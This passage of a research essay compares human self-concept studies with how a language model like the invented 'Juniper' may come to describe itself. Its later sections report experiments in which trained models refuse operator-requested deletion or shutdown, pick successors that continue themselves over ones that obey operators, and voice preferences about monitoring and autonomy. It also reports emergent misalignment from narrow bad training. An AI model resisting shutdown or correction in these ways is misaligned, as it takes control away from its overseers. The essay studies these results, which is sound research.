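| Spreading only to traits that the one rated depends on | 4,386 |
| As above, plus recall of feedback on similar traits | 4,356 |

In the versions with spreading, a trait one step away on the map changes half as much as the rated trait, and a trait two steps away changes a third as much. Allowing feedback to spread improved the fit a great deal, so the students evidently didn't treat each rating as a separate fact. The direction of the spread mattered much less. The fifth version fit only 26 of the 46 students better than the third did, which is close to the half expected by chance, although it also did better in the 2022 data. The last version has the best AIC, but the fifth does better on a criterion that penalizes complexity more heavily.

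Feedback changed self-ratings less on central traits in both samples. Assuming the 2023 coefficients are in standard deviations, a prediction error shifted the later self-rating by 0.108 on a trait with an average number of dependents, and by 0.073, about a third less, on a trait one standard deviation above the average. The effect explains only 0.3 percent of the variation in the students' later ratings, but it is the most original finding in this research because a rule that treats each trait separately can't produce it.

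Elder and colleagues attribute the resistance to a motive to keep the self-concept coherent, but certainty could have the same effect. A student probably has far more evidence about whether she is friendly than about whether she is thrifty, and would give a stranger's opinion of her friendliness less weight for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could persuade some students that a great deal depends on an unfamiliar trait and others that nothing depends on it, then give both groups the same feedback about the trait.

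### Other explanations for the positive bias

In the scanner study, the average learning rate was 0.354 for feedback that was better than expected and 0.080 for feedback that was worse. A few students with very high rates raised both averages. The medians were 0.136 and 0.039, so the typical student learned slowly from both kinds of feedback, but more than three times as fast when it was better than expected.

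Part of this difference may come from the model itself, which assumes that students rate themselves as they expect others to rate them and starts that expectation at 4, the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a student thinks well of herself, ignores the committee, and answers 6 every time. The committee gives her 7s and 4s equally often. With a single learning rate, the expectation would hover around 5.5, too low to match her answers. If the rate for good news is twice the rate for bad news, it hovers around 6. The best-fitting model would therefore show a bias toward good news, even though she hasn't learned anything.

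The students did learn something from the feedback, since it predicted their later ratings even after Elder and colleagues controlled for the earlier ones. The asymmetry in learning rates remains uncertain because none of the six versions of the model included a fixed tendency to rate oneself highly. A fair comparison would include a model with that tendency and equal learning rates.

Other experiments have not always found the asymmetry. In three experiments reported in *Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities* (2019), participants estimating their own abilities learned more from negative feedback than from positive, but they learned equally from both when they watched someone else's results. *A corticostriatal pathway mediating self-efficacy enhancement* examined self-evaluations after feedback from judges and found no positive bias in the group as a whole. Brotzeller and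 Gollwitzer (2024), in *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*, call the earlier findings inconsistent and test an explanation for the conflict.

The bias also seems to depend on the person. The researcher Leonie Koban told PsyPost that most people without social anxiety update their self-image more after positive feedback, whereas socially anxious people lack this bias and may even learn more from negative feedback. Kenny and DePaulo found that socially anxious students expected to make a poor impression on everyone they met. Koban's finding suggests how such an expectation could persist despite a lot of praise.

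A positive bias can arise even in someone who doesn't favor good news. Deffuant, Roubin and colleagues (2024), in *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation*, tested 1,509 people and found that they tended to respond less to feedback the higher they already rated themselves. Suppose Nadia's learning rate is 0.30 when she rates herself 5, and falls by 0.01 for every tenth of a point her self-rating rises. She hears two verdicts, one two points above her self-rating at the time and one two points below it. If the praise comes first, she rises to 5.60, where her rate is 0.24, and the criticism then lowers her to 5.12. If the criticism comes first, she falls to 4.40, where her rate is 0.36, and the praise then raises her to 5.12, so she ends up above where she started in either order.

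Feedback experiments need to measure changes over a series of verdicts, not just one, to distinguish Deffuant's rule from one with a higher learning rate for good news. The two rules make different predictions about someone whose self-rating has just fallen. Under Deffuant's rule, she becomes more responsive to criticism as well as to praise.

Researchers have also begun to model the opposite influence, that of people's self-views on what they learn about others' expectations. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) asked people about to enter a new social role to rate themselves, then estimate which traits someone well adapted to the role would have. After each estimate, they received feedback from reference groups. In the best-performing model, participants' self-concepts guided how they learned from this feedback. Their self-concepts had this influence even though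 they were in transition, a time when Kenny and DePaulo had expected people to be unusually open to others' opinions.

People's preference for flattering feedback also competes with keeping their self-concept stable. *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* (2025) contrasts research in which people take in whatever flatters them with research in which they protect their organized self-knowledge from lasting disruption. García-Arch, Korn and Fuentemilla, in *Self-utility distance as a computational approach to understanding self-concept clarity* (2025), compare the attributes people think they have with how useful they expect those attributes to be. A person might then resist a compliment because it doesn't fit their self-concept, or welcome it because the trait would be useful.

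### Feeling better than expected

Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017), in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, studied how people felt about themselves from moment to moment, rather than what they believed about their particular traits. Forty people (average age 23) uploaded a personal profile and returned a week later, believing that 184 strangers had judged it. Each stranger belonged to one of four groups, ranked from most to least approving, and participants knew which one. The most approving group liked them 85 percent of the time and the least approving 15 percent. On each trial, participants predicted whether a stranger liked them, then saw a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Every two or three trials, they also answered "How good do you feel about yourself at this moment?"

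In the winning model, each prediction error adds to or subtracts from a fixed baseline, and its effect then fades:

self-esteem now = baseline + 0.04 × (latest error + 0.65 × the one before + 0.65² × the one before that + …)

The numbers are averages across participants. Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, so someone who knows the odds expects 0.7 from the friendliest group and −0.7 from the harshest. Approval from a stranger in the friendliest group is a surprise of 0.3 and raises self-esteem by 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1. Approval from a stranger in the harshest group is a surprise of 1.7 and raises it by 0.068, more than five times as much. Six trials later, less than a tenth of either effect remains.

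On average, the model accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in a participant's self-esteem ratings. Adding a fixed tendency to predict being liked, a kind of term that Elder's models lacked, improved the fit. In a control task, participants watched someone else being liked or disliked and rated their own self-esteem. Their ratings did not show the same pattern, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

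The evidence that self-esteem depends on expectations as well as approval is weaker. Changes in self-esteem correlated at 0.18 with whether the feedback was approving. After Will and colleagues removed that effect, the changes correlated at only −0.06 with what participants had expected. Reviewers of their paper also asked whether its measures of prediction error could be separated from whether the feedback was good or bad, since the two are often highly correlated.

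If expectations do matter, self-esteem would respond to changes in how accepted a person is, not to the level of acceptance, so someone whom everyone has always liked would feel no better for hearing it again. Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022) took up this idea in a follow-up, *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*, as the title indicates. The idea might help explain why McNulty and Swann found no lasting gain in self-esteem among students whose roommates thought well of them, since by October the approval would no longer be a surprise.

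Will and colleagues told participants to report how they felt about themselves, not what they knew. The experiment therefore comes close to Cooley's original idea, but it provides no evidence that participants' beliefs about their own traits changed.

### Adolescents, adults and the perspective-taking network

Brain imaging seems to offer a way to study reflected appraisals without relying on self-report. If people consult others' opinions when they judge themselves, brain regions involved in thinking about other minds should be active even when nobody has asked them what others think.

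In 2009 Jennifer Pfeifer and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 12 adults aged 23 to 30 while they judged whether short phrases described them. Participants answered sometimes from their own point of view and sometimes from that of their mother, best friend or classmates. When answering from their own point of view, the adolescents showed more activity than the adults in medial prefrontal and parietal regions associated with thinking about oneself, and in regions associated with understanding other people, including the temporoparietal junction. Pfeifer and colleagues suggested that adolescents' self-views may rely more heavily on others' perspectives than adults' do.

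The looking-glass hypothesis predicts this finding, but the finding is weak evidence for it. With 12 people in each group, two averages must differ by about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and by more when researchers search the whole brain. Activity in a brain region is also an uncertain guide to what someone is thinking. The temporoparietal junction responds not only to perspective-taking but also, for example, to unexpected events that draw a person's attention. Suppose it is active in 80 percent of tasks that involve perspective-taking and 40 percent of tasks that don't. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that adolescents were taking others' perspectives should then raise that estimate only to 67 percent after seeing the activity.

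Even if a brain scan showed for certain that a person was thinking about other people's opinions, it wouldn't show how that thought affected their answer. Internalization and projection both involve such thoughts, so the direction of influence would still be unknown.

Later studies of adolescents also have difficulty separating internalization from projection. In *Direct and reflected self-concept show increasing similarity across adolescence*, Van der Cruijsen, Peters and colleagues (2019) asked adolescents to rate their physical, academic and prosocial traits as they saw them and as they thought their peers saw them. The gap between the two sets of ratings was smaller among older participants, and so was the difference in medial prefrontal activity. They interpreted this as a sign that adolescents internalize others' opinions, but the gap would also shrink if older adolescents were more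 likely to assume that their peers see them as they see themselves.

The right temporoparietal junction was more active when adolescents took their peers' perspectives than when they judged themselves directly, among those whose two sets of self-ratings agreed less. This makes sense if it takes effort to imagine an opinion that differs from one's own. It also means that people with more activity in a perspective-taking region don't necessarily adopt others' views more. *Longitudinal self-concept development in adolescence* (2023) found that self-ratings from the two perspectives developed in similar ways, and proposed that internalization happens largely before adolescence.

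### Brain activity during feedback

In a brain imaging study of adults, Korn and colleagues separated two parts of the response to social feedback. Activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to many kinds of reward, increased as the feedback became more flattering. Regions associated with understanding other minds were more active when the feedback was further from the person's own rating. According to the abstract reproduced by Bownds (2012), in *Brain imaging of the positive bias we place on social feedback*, medial prefrontal activity that combined the two predicted how biased each participant's updating was.

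In Will's experiment, prediction errors also correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, and changes in self-esteem with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Will and colleagues note that a review of 81 imaging studies linked part of this cortical area to the value people place on rewards in general. Its activity therefore can't show whether a participant has revised her opinion of herself or just enjoyed a compliment.

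Stronger brain responses to feedback don't reliably mean more change, either. German participants' medial prefrontal activity changed more during feedback than Chinese participants' did, yet they revised their ratings less. In Elder's scanner study, ventromedial responses to good and bad news differed more for traits that many other traits depend on, yet self-ratings changed least on those traits. Elder and colleagues interpret this as the brain protecting the self-concept, but the opposite pattern could also have been explained, as the brain responding less to feedback that the person is going to ignore.

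Electrical recordings from the scalp show the order of events better. In *Let's Talk About Each Other* (2021), pairs of people met, rated themselves and each other, and then saw the evaluations while researchers recorded their brain activity. When an evaluation contradicted a participant's self-view, the early response was stronger if the evaluation was unfavorable, and the later response was stronger if it was favorable. People apparently register criticism quickly. The researchers suggested that the later response might explain why flattering feedback changes self-views more.

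### Where the numbers on the screen come from

A learning rate lets researchers compare people, traits and types of feedback on one scale, which a before-and-after difference doesn't. But all the rates come from short sessions. Elder's students rated themselves again within about an hour, and Will's model keeps the baseline fixed during the task, so feedback in the model can't have a lasting effect. A rate of 0.3 measured in the scanner could mean almost no change a month later, or a large change if similar feedback continued.

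The participants also had little or no relationship with the judges. After a year of working with Tom, Nadia may decide that his standards are peculiar. A learning rule could include such changes in a judge's credibility, but researchers would need to observe the same pair over many exchanges to estimate them.

Above all, a participant who sees "4" on a screen knows what the committee supposedly thinks, whereas in ordinary life she usually has to guess because people hide their criticisms. Wallace and Tice point out that even an unbiased person should tend to overestimate others' opinions of her, because people express favorable opinions more often than unfavorable ones. We can use the learning rule to calculate by how much. Suppose half of Nadia's colleagues would give her an 8 and half a 4. Those who would give an 8 always say so, but the others speak up only one time in three. If she learns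 equally from everything she hears and nothing from silence, her expectation settles around 7. It settled at the same place when she heard every verdict and discounted the bad ones, so we can't tell from her expectation alone whether she is discounting criticism or her colleagues are withholding it.

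## What the human findings predict for a language model's self-description

Nadia's colleagues keep much of what they think of her to themselves, but people write freely about what language models are like in reviews, news stories, novels and forum posts. Developers train new models on this text. If a looking-glass process operates in language models, researchers could control the feedback far more closely than they can with people.

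### How a model comes to describe itself

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next word in a large body of text, which includes people describing themselves, stories about robots and complaints about earlier chatbots. They then post-train it, adjusting it toward the answers they want an assistant to give. When someone uses the assistant, the network also receives instructions from whoever offers the service and whatever the user writes.

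*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a network learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Plain statements can be evidence too. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of a sentence stating that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so.

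Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this account explains, but it would explain some strange self-descriptions. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning so that it mentioned a secret goal, the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

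A language model's descriptions of itself probably come from what people have written about people and from stories about imaginary machines. A looking-glass process would be narrower, because it would require text about what people think of the model, or expect it to be, to change how the model describes itself.

### Counterparts for the three quantities

Suppose a company releases an assistant named Juniper.

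| Quantity in people | Counterpart for Juniper | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-view | Its self-description | Ask Juniper to rate itself on each attribute |
| Perceived appraisal | Its account of what people think it is | Ask Juniper how users, developers or the public would rate it |
| Actual appraisal | What those people think of it | Survey them with the same questions |

Juniper's perceived appraisal is just its answer to a question, whether or not Juniper believes it. In one way it is easier to measure than a person's, because researchers can ask Juniper each question in a separate conversation, where it can't see its other answers.

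Actual appraisals are harder to match to the model, because surveys often ask about AI in general, and someone who calls AI a thief may still like Juniper. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months and scored them for warmth, competence and human-like qualities. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked both practitioners and the public about topics including the benefits and risks of AI and whether models can become conscious. Opinions also vary within the public. Cheng found that women, older people and people of color were more likely to attribute human qualities to AI, so an average may not describe anyone's view well.

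Most of the human studies compute correlations across people. Juniper is one model, so researchers would have to correlate its ratings across attributes, or compare many models. Correlations across attributes can be misleadingly high, since almost any assistant will describe itself as more helpful than cruel, and the people surveyed will almost always agree. Researchers should first subtract the average ratings for other assistants, as Elsaadawy and colleagues did with personality profiles.

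### Six predictions

1. Juniper's self-description should follow its account of what people expect more closely than it follows measured opinion. This is the classic finding from one-time studies of people. The most useful attributes for testing it are those on which Juniper is wrong about what people think. If users find it cold but it answers that they find it warm, it should describe itself as warm.

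2. Expectations that many sources share should outweigh one person's. Mead's generalized other implies this, and in every comparison that Kenny and DePaulo made, students' self-views were more closely related to how they thought people saw them in general than to how they thought one partner did. A test has to separate agreement from repetition, because a thousand documents could quote a thousand people who find Juniper evasive, or one critic a thousand times.

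3. Sources that seem knowledgeable should count for more. In Bergin's experiment, the size of a disagreement mattered only when the source was credible. A report from Juniper's developers that it is much less reliable than it claims should therefore change its self-description more than a report of a slight shortfall would. If the reports come from someone who has never used it, the size of the shortfall should matter little.

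4. Unsettled self-descriptions should move more than settled ones, especially if the source is sure of its opinion. Swann and Ely found this pattern in how people behaved. Researchers can measure how settled a description is by asking the same question in many wordings beforehand.

5. Statements of what Juniper is should work differently from instructions on how to act. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, found that calling children tidy did more to reduce littering than telling them to be tidy. "Juniper is patient" should therefore do more than "be patient" to change how Juniper describes itself, and the change should extend to situations that the statement doesn't mention.

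6. On ambiguous attributes such as having feelings, Juniper's self-description should be *less* closely related to what others actually think. This follows from Felson's study of football players.

Changes in odds are a better test of whether settled descriptions resist change than changes in percentages. Suppose Juniper describes itself as creative in 50 percent of its answers and as honest in 95 percent. If new text multiplies the odds of both descriptions by 1.5, "creative" rises to 60 percent and "honest" only to 96.6 percent. The text affected the odds of both equally, but comparing percentages makes the settled description seem more resistant.

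### Why feelings need a separate prediction

Juniper won't necessarily adopt people's opinion about whether it has feelings, even though nobody can easily check. Felson's players did not adopt their coaches' opinions on attributes such as "football sense" and "mental toughness", which are also hard to check. Kenny and DePaulo recount that the players' self-ratings on these attributes correlated instead with their general self-confidence, as rated by either the players or the coaches.

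Juniper's overall character might play the role that self-confidence plays in people. An assistant with a chatty, emotional manner might say it has feelings, and one with a dry manner might deny it, regardless of what the public believes. Surveys such as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covered both AI researchers and the public, could show what people actually believe. Juniper's self-description should match other people's views more closely on things they can check, such as whether it writes working code.

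A language model can also describe an ambiguous attribute very consistently. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that developers may want an assistant to deny having feelings because it is an AI. Marks and colleagues list other options, including training it to give a stock answer that the matter is unclear. Either way, Juniper could give the same answer every time because of its training, not because of any evidence about feelings.

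### The rival prediction from projection

Kenny and DePaulo reverse the order, arguing that people infer how others see them from how they see themselves. If the same is true of Juniper, its account of what people think of it comes from its self-description. If it describes itself as helpful, it will answer that people find it helpful. This would also make its self-description and its account of what people think agree more closely with each other than either agrees with surveys, so confirming the first prediction can't distinguish a looking-glass process from projection.

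Projection predicts that Juniper will assume that everyone has much the same opinion of it, as the students in the eight studies did. Researchers could ask Juniper separately what its developers, its users and its critics think of it, then check whether these accounts differ as much as the groups' real opinions do. But Juniper was trained on a great deal of text about how such groups disagree, so it may do better on this test than people do.

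A model's answers about what it is like and what people think of it may also not influence each other. A sentence such as "users love Juniper because it is so patient" describes both what Juniper is like and what people think of it. Training on many such sentences could shape both answers separately.

Experiments on copies of a model can estimate both influences. Suppose that:

self-description = *a* × perceived appraisal + other influences

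perceived appraisal = *b* × self-description + other influences

Here *a* is the strength of internalization and *b* the strength of projection. In an invented example, researchers train one copy of Juniper on documents reporting that people find it warm. Its estimate of how warm people find it rises from 4 to 6, and its self-rating rises from 5 to 5.6, so *a* is 0.6 / 2, or 0.3. They train a second copy to rate itself 7 instead of 5. Its estimate of people's opinion rises from 4 to 5.4, so *b* is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7. Both influences operate, but projection is stronger. Each ratio isolates one influence even if the self-rating and the estimate affect each other.

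The calculation assumes that each kind of training directly changes only one of the two answers. It fails if the first copy has only learned to associate the words "Juniper" and "warm". To check for this, researchers could train a third copy on documents saying that people used to find Juniper warm but have since changed their minds. If its self-rating rises too, the association is probably responsible. The documents could also say that the people quoted had never used Juniper, so that their opinion is no evidence about it, as in Stacey Sinclair's experiments.

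### Developers can set a self-description directly

To change Nadia's self-view, someone has to tell or show her something, and she may reject it, whereas developers can train a model to give a particular answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, wrote five definitions of what a model's "I" refers to, such as its trained parameters or the process now running. They trained models on 1,200 questions and answers for each definition, after filtering out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment. The training changed some of the models' choices as well as their answers about themselves, although it included nothing about what anyone thought of them.

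Developers can also train a model to take on a character without showing it a description of that character. *Open Character Training* (2025) gives one model a written list of traits, collects its answers, and trains a second model on those answers without the list. The second model learns to behave like the character on the list, and any self-description it then gives comes from examples of behavior.

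If a released assistant describes itself as its developers see it, they may have trained it to do so. The prediction that self-descriptions follow expected opinion more than measured opinion therefore holds only for attributes that the developers did not train it to describe, and outsiders seldom know which those are. The predictions about shared and knowledgeable sources hold up better, because researchers can test them on copies with the same earlier training. The prediction about settled descriptions still applies, but for a different reason. A person may resist feedback because she has years of evidence about herself, while Juniper may resist it because its developers trained it heavily on one answer.

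Direct training might also teach a model something its developers did not intend. Marks and colleagues argue that if developers train a model to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the network may infer that the Assistant believes it does and is lying. Miller and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the littering result, based on what an instruction implies. The argument about models is a prediction from the persona account, but it gives a reason to expect statements and instructions to have different effects even in a system without a child's pride.

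### People write down what they think of AI

Juniper's developers can train it on millions of frank remarks about AI, including insults that nobody would say to a colleague. The link from actual to perceived appraisals, the weakest in Kinch's chain, could therefore be much stronger in models than in people. If it is, Juniper's self-description might match perceived opinion about as well as it matches measured opinion, and the first prediction would fail even though a looking-glass process had shaped the self-description.

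Some gap will probably remain, because the people who write about AI are not a random sample of the public, and much of what they write is fiction. Marks et al. cite the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models that a network may draw on. Text about AI may therefore err toward alarm, unlike coworkers' remarks to each other, which err toward praise.

A new model's pretraining text also predates its release, so it can't include people's reactions to that model's release. *LLMs roleplay characters* observes that the first proper chatbot's training data contained nothing about how it behaved. Later models can learn from text about their predecessors. Juniper's account of public opinion should therefore fit surveys from before its training ended better than later ones. If opinion has changed since then, its self-description should follow the older opinion.

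Even a strong effect of such text may not be a looking-glass effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) showed that text about AI in pretraining affects how a model later answers as an assistant. But the added documents described AI systems making choices in high-stakes situations, and a model could learn from those without learning what anyone expects of it. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants also absorb traits from human characters they resemble, so the text doesn't have to be about AI. A test of whether knowledgeable sources have more influence should therefore hold the source's resemblance to the assistant constant, because an expert on AI may also write more like an assistant than an anonymous poster does.

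What people write about one model can also complete Kinch's cycle by shaping the next. *Selection pressures on LM personas* describes how public discussion of current models' characters shapes both later models and what users expect. If Juniper describes itself as shy and reviewers find this charming, its successor may learn from their reviews that Juniper is shy. Comparing successive versions would resemble the panel studies of roommates. As in those studies, other things may have changed in the meantime, in this case because the developers changed them.

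### One user's expectation during a conversation

The prediction that shared expectations outweigh one person's applies best to training, because any one person's opinion is a tiny part of the pretraining text. During a conversation, a single insistent user may well outweigh those expectations, because the user may supply nearly all of the text that the model didn't write.

The user may also change the model's behavior without stating an opinion. Scientific American describes an older experiment in which researchers gave people different expectations of the same chatbot. The chatbot became more positive with people who believed it was caring, presumably because they wrote to it differently. Psychologists call the human version *behavioral confirmation*. *Identity Negotiation* (Swann, 1987) describes experiments in which people became aggressive after someone else had learned to expect hostility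 from them. To measure how a stated opinion affects Juniper's self-description, researchers should therefore script the user's other messages so that only the opinion varies.

### Motives that may have no counterpart

According to Swann, people defend their self-views because a stable self-view helps them predict what will happen, keeps them out of situations in which they would fail, and preserves relationships with those who expect them to stay the same. People spent their own money to get feedback that confirmed their self-views. College students were more likely to plan to move out if their roommates saw them differently than they saw themselves, even when the roommates saw them more favorably.

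Juniper usually doesn't choose its users, and it has no group whose rejection would threaten it. There is therefore little basis for predictions that depend on a need to belong or on wanting to get along with someone, so none of the six predictions relies on either motive.

The predictions about shared opinions, knowledgeable sources and settled descriptions need no such motive, because they also follow from weighing evidence sensibly. If the errors in *n* people's opinions correlate with each other at ρ, together they are worth as much as this number of independent opinions:

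*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent reviewers, and ten copies of one review provide no more evidence than the original. A model may not weigh evidence this well. If Juniper responds as much to ten copies of one review as to ten independent reviews, it is responding to repetition, and the prediction about shared expectations fails.

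A model that lacks a human motive may still show the behavior that the motive produces in people. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) expected models to be free of self-love but found massive self-preferences across five studies, reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. People with human motives wrote the training text, so a model could reproduce the effects of pride without having pride itself. Juniper might accept praise more readily than criticism, but the human motive for doing so is not a reason to predict that it will.

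### Keeping "I" apart from "they"

A person who hears "you're cold" knows that someone else said it, but a model may not distinguish its own words from other people's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as part of the system's instructions, then asked the model who had written it. Only 7 of the 25 models recognized their own messages.

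If Juniper can't tell who made a remark, it may absorb the remark as a fact about itself. This would look like internalization, but it wouldn't involve perceived appraisals, and how much the source knows couldn't affect it. The prediction about credibility therefore applies only to models that keep track of sources. Li and colleagues tested messages within a conversation, so a model that failed their test could still have learned in training that reviewers and developers have different opinions of it.

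It can also be unclear whether an opinion is about Juniper. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's specification defines the assistant only as the participant that users interact with, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves open how Claude relates to the underlying network. Suppose reviewers call an earlier version of Juniper careless. Their opinion should affect Juniper's self-description if Juniper describes itself as the whole family of versions. It should matter less if Juniper describes itself as one set of trained parameters, because the reviewers were then talking about a predecessor.

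## Experiments on language models that bear on these predictions

Most of the relevant experiments had another purpose, such as making models safer or checking whether their accounts of themselves are true. Each covers only part of the looking-glass process, and few mention what anyone thinks of the model.

### Models' self-ratings and people's ratings of them

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models rate themselves with how people rate their answers. Earlier studies gave models human personality questionnaires, so a mismatch might only have meant that the questions suited people better. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as adding disclaimers nobody requested. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in separate conversations, and the answers pointed to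 five broad qualities. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them for the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Correlation across 25 models | Self-ratings and human ratings | Self-ratings and ratings by other models | Human ratings and ratings by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
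| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-ratings were almost unrelated to people's ratings of them. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because a perfect self-rating would still have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the quality being rated. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which gave human questionnaires to 12 open models, also reports a mismatch between the models' self-reports and their behavior.

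The results give mixed support to the idea that self-descriptions match other people's views better on traits that are easy to observe. Verbosity, which is easy to observe, had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that is borderline significant. Guardedness was the trait people rated most consistently, yet the models' self-ratings didn't track it at all. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people found it much more guarded. Contreras suggests that developers train models to present themselves as careful, regardless of how careful they are. People, too, guess others' impressions better on traits that are not strongly good or bad. Contreras left out questions about inner states, so the results don't test the separate prediction about feelings.

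The models' self-ratings of responsiveness agreed much better with other models' ratings than with people's, possibly because all these models learned a similar picture of a good assistant. A researcher who used a language model as a stand-in for public opinion could therefore mistake this agreement for internalization.

Contreras did not ask the models how people would rate them, so the correlation of 0.09 could mean that models don't know how they come across, or that they know but describe themselves differently. Studies that measure self-description, perceived appraisal and actual appraisal in the same model are hard to find, so there seems to be no test yet of the prediction that a model's self-description follows its account of what people expect more closely than it follows people's measured opinion.

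Such a study would also have to decide what counts as a self-description. Contreras asked about the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders (r = −0.07). The human ratings are also limited because people judged single replies, which is closer to recording a model's behavior than to asking regular users what they think of it.

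### Where an assistant's denials come from

When asked, many assistants say they are not conscious. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such answers through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The models' developers had released the training text and versions saved at many points in training, so Šekrst could count phrases in the text and see when they began to appear in the models' answers.

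The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for post-training. Pretraining used trillions of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word). The first stage of post-training, which used these dialogues, involved only about 0.6 billion tokens, but it made the model talk about itself as an AI by default. A later stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, suppressed its remaining claims to be conscious.

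For this attribute, developers' choices mattered more than anything the public had written. Even if the denials match the developers' opinion of the model, that isn't evidence of a looking-glass process.

The self-description was also less settled than it looked. Chat systems add hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst removed them, the models largely went back to answering as they had before post-training, and their self-descriptions changed more than they did with any rewording of the question. To find out how settled Juniper's self-description is, researchers would need to vary the format as well as the wording.

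The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. Šekrst cites a survey by DeTure that found stable denials across 115 models from more than 25 providers, but outsiders can't trace those denials to a training stage without the same access to the training text.

### Training a self-description directly

Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on definitions of what "I" refers to, then gave them choices that the training had not mentioned. In one scenario, an operator asked the model to approve a change that would end one thing, such as its parameters or its current goal, and leave the rest alone. In others, the model had to decide whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself, and whether to let another system take over its work before an operator shut the model down and deleted its parameters.

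| What the model learned that it is | Change in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Answers that an identical copy is itself | Approves replacement by an identical copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
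| Its preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| No such training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the training made models more willing to give up things they had not learned to identify with. A model that had learned to identify with its parameters usually refused to let an operator delete every copy of them, but it usually accepted deletion if the same parameters would survive elsewhere. When choosing a successor, models without the training picked one that followed the operator 96 percent of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41 to 46 percent of the time, and about as often made the successor a continuation of themselves.

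This supports part of the prediction about statements and instructions, since statements about what a model is affected choices they didn't mention. However, Hao and Ho had no comparison group trained on instructions such as "protect your parameters", whereas Miller and colleagues had a class that was told it *should* be tidy. Hao and Ho's statements also explained when each kind of self ends. A model that has learned it will end when its parameters are gone needs only one more step to refuse their deletion, and human writing is full of characters who would refuse in that situation.

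The size of the effects is uncertain. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and the choices were hypothetical. One untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision about its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts, which makes it a poor baseline. Still, the refusals in the first column rose on average for every definition, and most of the main effects appeared in all five models.

In work that Hao and Ho summarize, James Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed a group of related preferences about shutdown, the deletion of their parameters, memory, monitoring and autonomy.

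Both teams installed a self-description directly, without telling the models what anyone thought of them. Their results support the part of Kinch's cycle in which a self-view guides behavior, but don't show whether perceived appraisals shape self-descriptions.

A model's behavior can also influence how it describes itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or unpopular tastes in art. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times each, most of the models now gave many different answers and often failed to name the model or its developer. The researchers also trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the self-descriptions of one of these altered models. This copy misbehaved at least as much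 as one trained on the original bad examples.

This complicates comparisons between a model's self-description and its reviews. If an update makes Juniper careless, reviewers may call it careless, and Juniper may also start to describe itself differently without having learned anything from the reviews. The update would be a shared cause, like the muddled lessons that both Nadia and Tom can see.

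### Text about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. For one model, they removed most of that text. For two others, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. They then told the models that they were AI assistants and had them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

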